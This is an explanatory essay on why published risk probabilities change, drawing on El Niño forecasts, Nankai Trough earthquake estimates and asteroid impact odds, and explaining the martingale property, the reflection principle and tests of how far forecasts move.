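# Changing Risk Probabilities: Why They Mislead and How People Read Them

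## What it means when a published risk changes

Weather services, earthquake committees, space agencies and election forecasters publish probabilities of future events and revise them as evidence comes in. Most people hear about these probabilities as news that the chance of something has gone up or down since last month. People often read too much into such a change, so working out what it means takes psychology as well as probability theory.

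El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years and disrupts rainfall far beyond the region. Each month, the International Research Institute for Climate and Society (IRI) at Columbia University estimates the chance that one is developing. Its *February Climate Briefing* (2015) put the chance at 48%, down from 63% a month earlier. Two weeks later, El Niño had arrived. *Forecasting forecasts* (Hohle and Teigen, 2015), a psychology study of revised forecasts, begins and ends with this episode.

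An event given a 48% chance should happen about half the time, so El Niño's arrival doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. Nor does it show that the forecasts were getting worse, even though IRI's *El Niño Odds Reduced* (2015) had already lowered the figure from 76% to 63% in January. The arrival was also marginal. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which makes the official declaration, explained in *March 2015 ENSO discussion* (2015) that the ocean had been warm enough since September but the atmosphere had not yet responded. Winds, air pressure and rainfall then shifted just far enough for NOAA to declare what it called "an incremental crossing of the borderline", with a 50–60% chance of the conditions lasting through spring. They lasted until May 2016 and grew into a major event. Michelle L'Heureux, a NOAA climate scientist, later told State of the Planet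 (2019) that in March 2015 "we didn't have much inkling" of that.

The two percentages also described slightly different events, because the 63% was for January to March and the 48% was for February to April.

### A probability for something that happens once

Early 2015 happened only once, so nobody could count how often El Niño developed in those months. A probability for a single event therefore describes how strongly the evidence forecasters had on a given day supported one outcome over the others. *Betting on Climate Predictions* explains this through similar cases. If the chance of El Niño is 90%, then El Niño would fail to develop about one time in ten from similar starting conditions. The probability can also be read as a price. Someone who believes the chance is 48% should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 48 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if El Niño develops.

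The event also needs a definition precise enough for people to agree afterwards on whether it happened. *Official NOAA CPC ENSO Probabilities* (Climate Prediction Center, 2026) distinguishes El Niño, its cold counterpart La Niña, and neutral conditions by the temperature in one part of the Pacific over a three-month season. The dividing lines are half a degree Celsius above and below average. A team of about ten people weighs several models and the latest observations, then divides 100% among the three outcomes. In October 2026 the team gave April to June 2027 a 45% chance of El Niño, 54% of neutral conditions and 1% of La Niña.

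One outcome cannot show whether 48% was the right number. The usual check is whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of X% happen about X% of the time. Suppose a weather service has issued a hundred forecasts of 20% and a hundred of 70%. The service is calibrated if about 20 events in the first group and about 70 in the second happened. If only 45 in the second group happened, the service is overconfident, and a sensible reader would treat its next 70% forecast as closer to 45%.

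NOAA scientists checked one climate model's six-month forecasts and found that when the model's output was a 90% chance of El Niño, El Niño followed about 60% of the time. NOAA corrects the raw output statistically before using it, which removes most of the problem. The scientists also wrote in their post that a reliable model giving 90% must miss one time in ten, a mistake that a reader caught in the comments. Such a model will miss about that often over a long run, but the chance of no misses in ten independent cases is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The scientists agreed that ten cases are far too few, and added that even their thirty years of reconstructed forecasts were not really enough.

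A forecast can be well calibrated and still leave out useful information. A forecaster who ignored the ocean and quoted the long-run frequency of El Niño every month would be well calibrated and would never revise the number. Published probabilities change because forecasters use information that the long-run frequency leaves out. Forecasters who use different information can also reach different probabilities without either being at fault. IRI's 48% came from models alone, while IRI's *ENSO Forecast* (2015) reported the official figure of 50–60% from two weeks earlier, which included human judgement.

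### Three reasons a published number changes

Sometimes a published risk changes because the hazard itself has changed, as when a hurricane turns towards a coast. On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck the western edge of the Nankai Trough, a trench off Japan's Pacific coast where one tectonic plate slides under another. Earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9 recur there roughly every 100 to 150 years. The Japan Meteorological Agency concluded that the August quake had made a stronger one more likely, according to ABC News' *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion*. Naoshi Hirata, the seismologist who chairs the government's Earthquake Research Committee, put the chance of a larger quake in the next week or so at about one in several hundred, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*. The standing estimate for a megaquake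 was 70–80% over thirty years, or roughly one in a thousand per week if the risk is spread evenly. So the danger was perhaps a few times its usual level, but still small. It had risen because a fault had slipped and changed the state of the rock around it.

Hazards also change slowly. Strain builds up along the Nankai Trough every year, and the committee recalculates its thirty-year figure each January to allow for the time that has passed. Kyodo News' *Chance of Japan's Nankai Trough megaquake raised to 80%* (2025) covered one of these routine updates, in which "70 to 80 percent" became "approximately 80 percent". Rounding made the increase look larger than it was. The more exact range, which Fortune (2025) printed, rose by one point, from 74–81% to 75–82%, because another year had passed without an earthquake.

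In other cases the hazard stays the same and people learn more about it. Apophis is an asteroid that will pass close to Earth in 2029, and for years astronomers could not rule out a collision on a later pass. In March 2021 two American radar stations measured its distance and speed. These measurements helped cut the uncertainty in its predicted 2029 position from hundreds of kilometres to a few, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026). They ruled out every remaining impact scenario, including one in 2068, so the agency could take Apophis off its risk list even though the asteroid's orbit had not changed. New evidence can also raise anumber. The impact probability of another asteroid, 2024 YR4, passed 1% in January 2025 before an eventual all-clear, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*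 (2026).

A published risk can also change because the forecasters change their method. In September 2025 Japan's committee replaced its "approximately 80%" for the Nankai Trough with "approximately 60–90% or higher", and published a second estimate of 20–50% beside it. The Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025) explains where the two ranges came from. The old figure relied on measurements of how far the earthquakes of 1707, 1854 and 1946 had lifted the ground at a single port. Critics objected that the committee had ignored the errors in those measurements and had used a model it applied to no other earthquake. The committee reworked the calculation to allow for the errors, which gave 60–90%. It also ran the model it uses for earthquakes elsewhere, which needs no uplift data, and got 20–50%. It could not establish that either model was scientifically better,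 and it advised emphasising the higher range for the sake of preparedness.

No ground movement or other sign of greater danger prompted the new figures. The committee explicitly told the public that the risk had not increased, and The Star's *Japan gov't panel revises chance of megaquake in Nankai Trough* (2025) includes that statement. The headline of Nation Thailand's *Japan updates probability of Nankai Trough megaquake to as high as 90%* (2025) suggests a rise, although the article includes the same caution. Tokyo Weekender reported that the mayor of Shizuoka, a city in the threatened area, called the pair of ranges "extremely confusing".

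The method behind El Niño forecasts has changed too. In 2026, NOAA began comparing the temperature of the key stretch of the Pacific with that of the rest of the tropics instead of with a thirty-year average (Climate Prediction Center, *CPC adopts Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)*, 2026). The same water temperature can now produce a different reading, and so a different probability.

An editor could have used the headline "risk rises" for the August 2024 advisory, for 2024 YR4 in January 2025, and for the new top of the Nankai range in September 2025, because a published figure had gone up each time. But the danger itself had grown only in August 2024. A rough test is whether the danger would have changed even if nobody had been measuring or calculating. The test won't sort every case cleanly, because a figure can change for several reasons at once. The September 2025 revision drew on new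 research into the old uplift data, so it partly reflected new evidence. A storm forecast can change overnight both because the storm moved and because a reconnaissance aircraft sent back better readings.

Hohle and Teigen suggest that readers confuse a change in a thing with a change in the prediction of that thing. When a scientist raises her forecast of sea-level rise by 2100 from 20 to 40 centimetres, readers may react as though the sea itself had risen, in which case it would be reasonable to expect it to keep rising. Hohle and Teigen offer this as a possible explanation of their results but did not test it directly.

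### Four questions about a new number

The El Niño of late 2026 is a harder case than the one in 2015 because the published chance fell while the hazard grew. NOAA forecasters were estimating the chance of a historic event, stronger than any since 1950, which they defined as a three-month average at least 2.5°C above normal on the new index. Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), dated 8 October, gave an 83% chance for October to December. Over the next month the ocean warmed further, and the main temperature index rose from 2.1°C to 2.5°C. Yet Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), dated 12 November, gave a chance of about 60% for the same three months.

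These facts are compatible. The October figure already allowed for a good deal of further warming, so the chance of a record can fall if the warming is slower than forecasters expected. It is hard to tell whether that happened, because the November text gives no reason for the drop. It describes the odds as "remaining at better than even" and does not repeat the 83%.

Someone who sees the new figure may want to know any of four things:

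- How likely is the event?
- Which way is the number going?
- How far might it still move?
- When will the matter be settled?

The current estimate, meaning the most recent published probability, measures only how likely an event is. Events with the same or nearly the same probability can differ on the other three points, so readers cannot infer those points from the percentage.

A risk of 60% is the same estimate whether it was 83% or 40% last month, so readers need the earlier figure to know which way it moved. When forecasters have made full use of their evidence, the possible future estimates, weighted by their chances, average out to the current one (the martingale property), so the last revision is no guide to the next. Most people instead expect a change to continue in the same direction, which is called the trend effect. Anyone who extrapolated IRI's El Niño probabilities as they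 fell from 76% to 63% to 48% would have gone into March 2015 expecting another fall.

How much a probability might still change also varies widely between events that look equally likely. The probability of the Nankai megaquake was about 80% in January 2025, and that of the record El Niño was 83% in October 2026. The El Niño figure fell 23 points in five weeks. The Nankai figure had risen about one point in a year, and would probably have kept rising at that pace if the committee had kept its method. A town council could correctly have treated both events as about 80% likely, but it would have been badly wrong to plan on both figures staying about the same until its next meeting.

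The same two risks also differ in when they will be settled. The measurements for October to December 2026 will be complete soon after the new year. The Nankai earthquake has no such date. Hirata said it "may be more than 30 years away but may come within a year", in Adnkronos' *Japan Revises Nankai Trough Megaquake Probability* (2025). The committee restarts its thirty-year window every January, so only an earthquake can settle the question. By contrast, radar settled the question of whether Apophis would hit Earth in 2068 47 years ahead of the date.

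For anyone deciding whether to act now or wait for better information, when the question will be settled and how much the estimate is likely to change before then can matter as much as the percentage. Agencies publish little of this information. The November 2026 discussion does include the date the next estimate is due, 10 December, which is useful.

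## Why a good forecast has no expected direction

Suppose a forecaster gives a river a 30% chance of flooding this weekend, and an upstream gauge will report tonight. She thinks there is a 40% chance of a high reading, which would raise her estimate to 60%. A low reading would lower it to 10%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%, her original estimate.

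Any consistent set of numbers would have given the same result. Write H for the flood and E for a high reading. The gauge will either read high or not, so the chance of a flood is the chance of a flood with a high reading plus the chance of a flood without one:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The chance that two things both happen is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. So:

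P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

This is the law of total probability. The left side is today's estimate. The right side is the sum of the two estimates the forecaster could hold tomorrow, each multiplied by the chance that she will hold it. Today's estimate therefore equals the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, which is the martingale property. The same steps work for any number of possible readings. They also work for any number of revisions, because tomorrow's estimate will be the average of the possible estimates for the day after.

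Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a flood at 30% but expects her estimate to average 35% next week. She then already believes that her evidence supports 35%, and she should raise her estimate now. If she stayed at 30%, she would be willing to sell a ticket for 30 cents today that pays a dollar if there is a flood, while expecting to pay 35 cents on average to buy it back next week.

"Expect" here refers to an average. In everyday speech it often means "think likely", and a good forecaster can expect her estimate to rise in that sense. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle the matter. Her estimate has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling by 99 points. The average change is zero, so she has no reason to change her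 estimate before she opens the paper.

### An asteroid whose risk will probably rise

Astronomers can seem to break this rule. The European Space Agency (ESA) put the impact probability of asteroid 2024 YR4 at 1.2% on 29 January 2025, and told readers that such a probability "often rises at first before quickly dropping to zero". D'Abramo (2010), in *How to defuse Earth impact threat announcements*, had called the same pattern typical fifteen years earlier. Readers may wonder why astronomers didn't publish the higher number straight away if they knew the probability would probably go up, or publish zero if they knew it would probably end there.

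Measurements of an asteroid's path always contain errors, so they leave a range of places where it could be on the day of a possible impact. In a post of 6 February, ESA showed this range for 2024 YR4 as 500 simulated positions along a line about two million kilometres long, or 160 times the width of Earth. The impact probability is roughly the share of those positions that fall on Earth. Earth covers about 0.6% of the line's length, but the published figure was 1.8% because the simulated positions were more tightly packed near Earth. New observations shorten the line, and as long as Earth is still on it, Earth takes up a larger share.

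In a simplified case, the impact probability starts at 1% and each batch of observations rules out a tenth of the remaining positions. After the first batch, there is a 90% chance that Earth is still in the remaining region, in which case the estimate rises to 1.11% (1% ÷ 0.9). There is a 10% chance that Earth is in the part ruled out, in which case the estimate drops to zero. The average is 0.9 × 1.11% + 0.1 × 0% = 1%, the same as the starting estimate.

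The table follows 10,000 such asteroids, of which 100 will hit.

| Batches of observations | Impact probability if Earth is still in the region | Asteroids out of 10,000 for which it is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 9,000 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 5,905 |
| 11 | 3.2% | 3,138 |
| 22 | 10.2% | 985 |
| 33 | 32.4% | 309 |
| 43 | 92.8% | 108 |

Multiplying the second column by the third gives about 100 in every row, because astronomers never rule out the 100 asteroids that will hit. The estimate rises as they rule out the others.

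About 31% of the asteroids get through eleven batches, and by then their impact probability has more than tripled to 3.2%. A miss is still about 97% likely, because 3,038 of the 3,138 remaining asteroids will miss. At the next revision, the estimate has a 90% chance of rising to 3.5% and a 10% chance of falling to zero, a drop about nine times as large as the rise. The average change is therefore zero, as it was at the start, even though the estimate has risen eleven times in a row.

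ESA's prediction would be right for 89% of these asteroids, because the estimate rises at least once for 9,000 of them and later falls to zero for 8,900 of those. An astronomer could therefore announce at the outset that the risk will probably rise and then fall to zero, but her best estimate would still be 1%. She would be ignoring the 69% of asteroids that she will clear before the estimate reaches 3.2% if she published that number in advance, and the 100 that hit if she published zero.

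Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, explained this pattern in *Low-flying rocks* (2025), when the impact estimate for 2024 YR4 was near its peak. He wrote that the chance that the estimate has already gone to zero grows with time, so the estimate must be higher in the remaining cases for the overall average to stay the same.

Real cases are more complicated. Popular Science's *How do scientists calculate the probability that an asteroid could hit Earth?* (2025) describes the uncertain region as an ellipse that shrinks as observations come in. Positions near its centre are usually more likely than positions near its edge, and the ellipse has no sharp edge. If it shrinks towards a point well away from Earth, the impact probability can fall in several steps instead of one.

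### How high an estimate can climb

The martingale property also limits how often a small risk estimate can turn into a large one. An estimate that starts at p has at most a p/a chance of ever reaching a higher level a. For example, a 1% estimate has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50%.

To see why, imagine that someone buys the dollar ticket at its fair price, p. She plans to sell it the first time the price reaches a, and otherwise to keep it until the outcome is known. If prices are always fair, no such plan can make or lose money on average, so she must get back p on average. Whenever the price reaches a, she gets at least a. In all other cases she gets zero or more. So:

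(chance of reaching a) × a ≤ p

Dividing both sides by a gives the bound. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives a formal proof using the optional stopping theorem. Under suitable conditions, the theorem guarantees that a martingale's average stays the same even if the rule for when to stop watching depends on what has happened so far.

In the asteroid example, the chance of reaching 3.2% is 31%, which equals the bound. The estimate there can only keep climbing or go to zero. In other cases an estimate may jump past a, or the forecaster may stop revising it somewhere in between, and the chance of reaching a is then below the bound. Carlsmith states the bound as a rule for one's own beliefs, under which nobody should think their estimate of something is more than 50% likely to double later, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold.

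The bound also applies to falls, because a fall in the chance of an event is a rise in the chance that it won't happen. When NOAA's probability of a record El Niño fell from 83% to about 60%, the probability of no record rose from 17% to about 40%. A forecaster who uses her evidence perfectly could still see a fall that large at some point before the outcome is known up to 17/40, or about 43%, of the time. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the October figure was wrong.

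Sports broadcasters' live win probabilities show how easily people misjudge these chances in hindsight. On 5 November 2019, the Chicago Bulls led the Los Angeles Lakers by 18 points in the third quarter, and ESPN gave the Bulls a 96.9% chance of winning. The Bulls lost by six. In *The Blown Lead Paradox*, Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026) calculated how often such losses should happen if the probabilities are sound.

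The answer follows from the bound. Suppose one team starts with a chance p of winning, and its probability moves without jumps. It will reach some higher level x with probability p/x. From there, it loses with probability 1 − x, so the chance that it reaches x and then loses is p(1 − x)/x. For the other team, which starts at 1 − p, the chance is (1 − p)(1 − x)/x. The chance that either team reaches x and then loses is the sum of the two, (1 − x)/x, provided neither team started above x.

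For x = 90% the result is one in nine, so in about 11% of games the eventual loser should at some point have had a 90% chance of winning. A collapse from 96.9% should happen in only about 3.2% of games, but at that rate the 8,276 basketball games in Pipping-Gamón and Wyner's data would include about 265 such collapses.

The same hindsight problem affects asteroids. In the simplified example, 3,038 of the 9,900 asteroids that miss, or 31%, first reach an impact probability of 3.2%. Someone looking back at one of them might conclude that astronomers had overreacted, but even a perfect forecaster would raise the same alarm about that many harmless asteroids.

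### Trusting a future opinion

Philosophers know a closely related rule as the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. In symbols:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Cr₀ is a person's credence, or degree of belief, today, and Cr₁ is her credence at some later time. The principle requires her credence in A today to be r, on the supposition that her later credence in A will be r. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. If she doesn't know what her later credence will be, she should average over the possibilities, which gives the martingale property again.

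Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who breaks a rule will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that she will put the probability of a storm at 60% next week. She also thinks that if she does, the storm has a 40% chance of coming, which violates reflection. A bookmaker buys a ticket from her for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the storm comes, and they agree to cancel the deal unless her figure next week is 60%. If it is, he sells the ticket back to her for 60 cents and makes 20 cents. He also bets her 10 cents, at even odds, that her figure won't be 60%. He ends up 10 cents ahead whatever happens, although she thought each bet was fair when she made it.

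Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, describes the martingale property in terms of evidence. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay widely read in the online rationalist community, he derives it from the law of total probability, as above. He emphasises that anyone who thinks an observation would support a theory must accept that its absence would count against the theory. If the supporting observation is very likely, seeing it can add only a little confidence, and not seeing it must take away a lot.

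Yudkowsky's main example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. Accusers took a bad life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, reasoning that witches try to look virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Such an accuser would become more certain whatever he observed. Someone who reasons consistently can't do this, because if every possible observation would raise his estimate, he should have raised it before looking.

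Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem about what evidence supports. Reflection is a stronger requirement that people trust the opinion they will actually hold later, whatever their reason for holding it. The two agree only when people will respond correctly to their evidence, which is why most objections in the literature are to reflection.

### Forgetting, bad judgement and wrong models

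The flood forecaster's revisions averaged zero because she would still have today's evidence tomorrow, would respond to the gauge in the way she now thinks right, and had assigned sensible probabilities to the possible readings. Briggs makes the conditions on memory and response explicit, requiring people to obey reflection only if they are certain that they will receive true evidence and update on it by conditionalization. This is the ordinary rule for updating, which replaces the old probability of H with the probability of H given what they have learned.

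Forgetting breaks this condition. In a case from the philosopher William Talbott, a woman eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti about one night in ten. She will then put the probability that she ate it tonight at 10%. She can foresee this fall from near certainty, yet it would be absurd for her to doubt what is on her plate now. Here the later self should defer to the earlier one, who has more evidence. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, therefore limits van Fraassen's rule to learning and other improvements, and adds a backward-looking rule for forgetting and other losses.

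Frank Arntzenius describes a stranger case. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the trip with false memories of mountains. She is on the mountain path and knows it. She also knows that once she arrives, she will put the chance that she came by the mountains at 50%. Her memories will be intact and accurate, but she won't be able to tell whether they are real.

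Expected irrationality has a similar effect. David Christensen imagines a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who is about to take it can predict her future estimate exactly and should ignore it. A bookmaker could still profit from her, but only because she will accept a terrible bet once the drug has taken effect. For Briggs, a Dutch book of this kind reveals justified self-doubt, not inconsistency in the person's current beliefs. *Diachronic Dutch Books* also accepts that people can violate reflection without being incoherent, but adds that many of Briggs's examples need adjusting before they work. Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of his critics' cases to Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him, and defended his principle with a new argument that did not rely on Dutch books.

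A small risk of irrationality shifts the expected future estimate only slightly. Suppose someone gives a claim 10%, and there is a 2% chance that something unrelated to its truth will leave her 99% convinced of it. If that doesn't happen, her future estimates will average 10%. Her expected future estimate is then 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 11.8%. She should stay at 10%, and the 1.8-point gap measures how much she distrusts her future judgement.

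It can be hard to tell whether a foreseen change of mind would be an error or an improvement. In 2021, for example, the philosopher Carlsmith estimated a 5% risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these estimates implied a risk of about 8% if such AI arrived. But when he imagined actually facing such AI, he expected to be much more worried than that.

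He decided to give weight to the worry he expected to feel, because his future self would have seen more, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. By contrast, he says, someone with a flying phobia who knows a crash will seem more likely once she is on board shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand. He also allows that his 5% may have been a mistake. If so, the p/a bound is no reason to stay close to it, because the bound assumes the starting estimate was sound.

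Luc Bovens's example of a small-town scientist is less convincing as an exception. She has what looks like strong evidence for a major discovery, but she knows that most scientists in her position find good reasons to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs thinks she should stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, because expecting such evidence is different from having it. But the other scientists' record is evidence she already has. If most claims like hers fail, hers is probably weaker than it looks, and she should lower her estimate now. Likewise, a forecaster who knows that her early estimates usually turn out too high should lower them now.

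For public agencies, a change of method is a more realistic exception. Briggs imagines an agnostic considering a university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. He is fairly sure he would leave as a believer, but enrolling is no evidence that God exists. The second, lower estimate that Japan's earthquake committee published for the Nankai Trough is a milder parallel. A resident who knew this estimate was coming, and who trusted the uplift measurements it left out, could have predicted a lower number without believing the danger was any smaller.

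A forecaster may also remember everything and reason carefully, but from a wrong model. Her revisions will still average zero by her own calculations, but someone with a better model may be able to predict their direction. In his account of 2024 YR4, Lumley says the average stays the same only if the randomness in the predictions is roughly right.

Starting assumptions, called priors, can matter a great deal when data are scarce. *Systematic ranging and late warning asteroid impacts* (2015) tested this on Hayabusa, a Japanese spacecraft that returned to Earth in 2010, by treating it as a newly found object. The paper calculated the impact probability from three observations, then again after adding three more. The probability rose from 0.27% to 17% with a flat prior, which favoured no distance or speed over another, and from 0.2% to 2% with a prior based on the known population of asteroids.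 With Jeffreys' prior, a standard mathematical choice when little is known in advance, it fell from 94% to 24%.

All three calculations used the same observations and updated correctly, but their estimates did not all move in the same direction. Under the flat prior, the chance of a rise that large was at most 1.6%, by the p/a bound. That doesn't show that the flat prior was wrong, because Hayabusa was coming down, and the estimate for any object that will hit must eventually climb to 100%. A prior has to be judged on forecasts for many objects, including those that miss.

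D'Abramo argues that published impact probabilities are generally far too high. He divides the rate at which asteroids of a given size hit Earth by the rate at which monitoring systems add them to their risk lists. For an asteroid about 300 metres across, the result is less than one in a million. Yet Apophis, which is about that size, had an impact probability of about 1 in 38 for 2029 soon after its discovery. If the published probability for a typical listed asteroid were inflated that much, anyone could predict that the probability would fall on average.

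But D'Abramo's ratio describes the average asteroid on the list, most of which have tiny impact probabilities. Apophis stood out because of its own measured path, which the ratio does not include. A fair test would add up the probabilities of all the listed asteroids and compare the total with the number that hit. This would take too long for large asteroids, because by the formula D'Abramo uses, one of at least 300 metres hits Earth about every 44,000 years.

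Sports provide enough outcomes to test this. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner collected ESPN's live win probabilities for the 2018–2024 seasons and scored each game by comparing the eventual loser's highest win probability with what a sound model would produce. With a sound model, no more than 5% of games should fall in the most extreme 5% of the scale. In American football 4.5% did, and they found no sign of a problem. In basketball 6.3% did, an excess of 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3).

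Yeh and colleagues had earlier found the basketball probabilities broadly calibrated from one update to the next, so a forecast can do well on that check and still produce too many dramatic collapses. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner found the same fault when they looked at the first moment a basketball team's probability reached 95%. Those teams lost more often than ESPN's figures implied. A viewer who knew this could expect the probability to fall slightly, on average, after first reaching 95%, which would be impossible if the martingale property held.

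## How far an estimate can be expected to move

A good estimate is as likely to change as the evidence warrants, but its expected change is zero. It can still move a lot. Suppose astronomers give an asteroid a 3% chance of hitting Earth in a few years, and a month of observations will nearly settle the question. There is a 1 in 32 chance that the new measurements will keep Earth in the asteroid's projected path and raise the estimate to 96%. Otherwise the estimate will fall to zero. The probability-weighted average is 96% ÷ 32 = 3%, as the martingale property requires.

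A woman's name is one of 100 in a box, and in two months a court will draw three of them for jury service. Her chance of being drawn is also 3%, but nothing she could read or measure beforehand would help her predict the draw, so her estimate will stay at 3% until it happens.

Expected movement puts a number on this difference. It is the variance of the estimate on a chosen future date. To calculate it, take each value the estimate might have by then, square its distance from the current estimate, and average the squares, weighted by their chances. For the asteroid after one month:

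1/32 × (0.96 − 0.03)² + 31/32 × (0 − 0.03)² = 0.0279

The juror's estimate has only one possible value in a month's time, so its expected movement is zero.

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is in percentage points, and for the asteroid it is about 17. The typical change is much smaller, because the estimate falls by 3 points 31 times out of 32. Nearly all the variance comes from the rare jump of 93 points.

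Expected movement also depends on the period it covers. Over a period that includes the draw, the juror's estimate will go to 0% or 100%, and its expected movement is 0.03 × 0.97² + 0.97 × 0.03² = 0.0291. The asteroid estimate's expected movement is also 0.0291 by the time the outcome is certain, but about 96% of that comes in the first month. An agency deciding whether to spend heavily on deflecting the asteroid might therefore do well to wait a month if it can, whereas the juror would learn nothing by putting off her holiday plans for that long.

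### The total is p(1 − p)

The two totals match because both estimates started at 3%. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) showed that if a forecaster starts at probability p and revises consistently until the outcome is known, the expected sum of her squared revisions is p(1 − p), regardless of how or when the evidence arrives. Two mathematicians had noted this equality in a 1977 footnote, but Augenblick and Rabin turned it into a test of whether people revise their beliefs sensibly.

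The proof is short. Call π(1 − π) the uncertainty of an estimate π. It is 0.25 at 50% and shrinks to zero at 0% and 100%. If the forecaster revises her estimate from π to π′, multiplying out the brackets confirms that:

(π′ − π)² = [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] + (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The left side is the squared revision, and the square brackets contain the fall in uncertainty. The last term is zero on average, because she already knows π and the possible values of π′ average π. So the average squared revision equals the average fall in uncertainty. Over a whole series of revisions, uncertainty falls from p(1 − p) to zero, so the squared revisions add up to p(1 − p) on average.

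Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%. The squared revisions add up to 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, the estimate falls to 0% and stays there, for a total of 0.0625. The average is 0.1875, or 0.25 × 0.75.

For an estimate that starts at 50%, the squared revisions add up to 0.25 on average. A ten-point revision adds 0.01 to that total, so a forecast that starts at 50% and always moves ten points at a time will make 25 revisions on average before it reaches 0% or 100%. A perfectly consistent forecaster could easily produce an election forecast that changes by ten points two dozen times, though many people would call it erratic. An estimate that starts at 3% and moves one point at a time will make 291 revisions on average.

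The changes need to be squared because their unsquared total depends on the size of the steps, so it can't show whether a forecast has moved too much. In five-point steps, the forecast that starts at 50% needs 100 revisions on average, for a total of 500 points, compared with 250 in ten-point steps. Smaller steps would increase the total without limit.

The formula gives the total expected movement but not how it is spread over time. *Volatility in Prediction Markets* (Xi, Moallemi and colleagues, 2026) studies how far prices move on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. It starts by assuming that uncertainty resolves evenly over the time remaining, so the expected movement per day, measured as variance, is p(1 − p) divided by the number of days left. An event at 50% with 100 days to go would have a daily variance of 0.0025, or a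 standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If it were still at 50% with four days left, the standard deviation would be 25 points.

Xi and colleagues added a term for trading activity and used the formula to make about 6.8 million forecasts of how far prices would move in the next hour. The expanded formula beat a standard financial model of volatility by 15% on a score that rewards narrow ranges and penalises ranges that miss the next price. Contracts on economic data came closest to the smooth pattern, while sports contracts moved more in jumps. The jury draw is the extreme case, because all its movement comes at the end.

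### Testing published odds

Squared revisions are never negative, so the reasoning behind the p/a bound also applies to their sum. The chance that the sum reaches 20 times p(1 − p) is at most one in 20. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the sum therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 5. Augenblick and Rabin proved that the exact 5% cutoff for such a forecast is below 2.07, and their calculations suggest it is about 1.31.

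Large swings in published odds can be well within these limits. *Election Predictions as Martingales* (Taleb, 2017) listed a revision from 48% to 15% among the "stark errors" of forecasters in the 2016 US presidential election. The square of that revision is 0.109, less than half the 0.25 expected in total from a starting estimate of 48%. By the p/a bound, a sound forecast could fall that far at some point up to 61% of the time. NOAA cut the chance of a record El Niño from 83% to about 60%, a squared revision of 0.053 against an expected total of 0.141. The cut also raised the uncertainty to 0.24, so the expected future movement was larger in November than in October.

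A forecast that went from 90% to 10%, back to 90% and down to 10% again would be more suspect. Its squared revisions add up to 1.92, more than 20 times the expected 0.09, and a consistent forecaster would produce a total that large less than 5% of the time.

A single series of estimates can't show that a forecaster revises too little. Suppose a politician has an even chance of reaching election day without a gaffe, and will win if he does and lose otherwise. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so half the time a correct estimate rises from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares sum to almost zero.

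With many series, researchers can divide the average movement by the average fall in uncertainty. The ratio should be close to 1. A higher ratio means estimates tend to drift back towards 50%, so they were too extreme. A lower ratio means estimates tend to drift away from 50%. The ratio tests only consistency, so a forecaster who never sees half the evidence can still pass. It also misses errors in revisions that start from exactly 50%, where the last term of the equation is zero whatever the forecaster does.

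Augenblick and Rabin calculated the ratio for volunteer forecasters, a baseball algorithm and a betting exchange. *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices* (Augenblick and Lazarus, 2023) made a similar comparison for options on the S&P 500 share index. An option's payout depends on the index's level on a fixed date, so option prices imply probabilities for different returns.

| Source of the probabilities | Period | Sample | Movement relative to uncertainty resolved |
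|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events | 2011–2014 | 291 events | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs, a baseball statistics website | 2006–2010 | 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a British betting exchange | 2006–2014 | 286,257 sports events | 1.05 |
| S&P 500 options, corrected for noise | 1996–2018 | 1,809 series | 2.23 |

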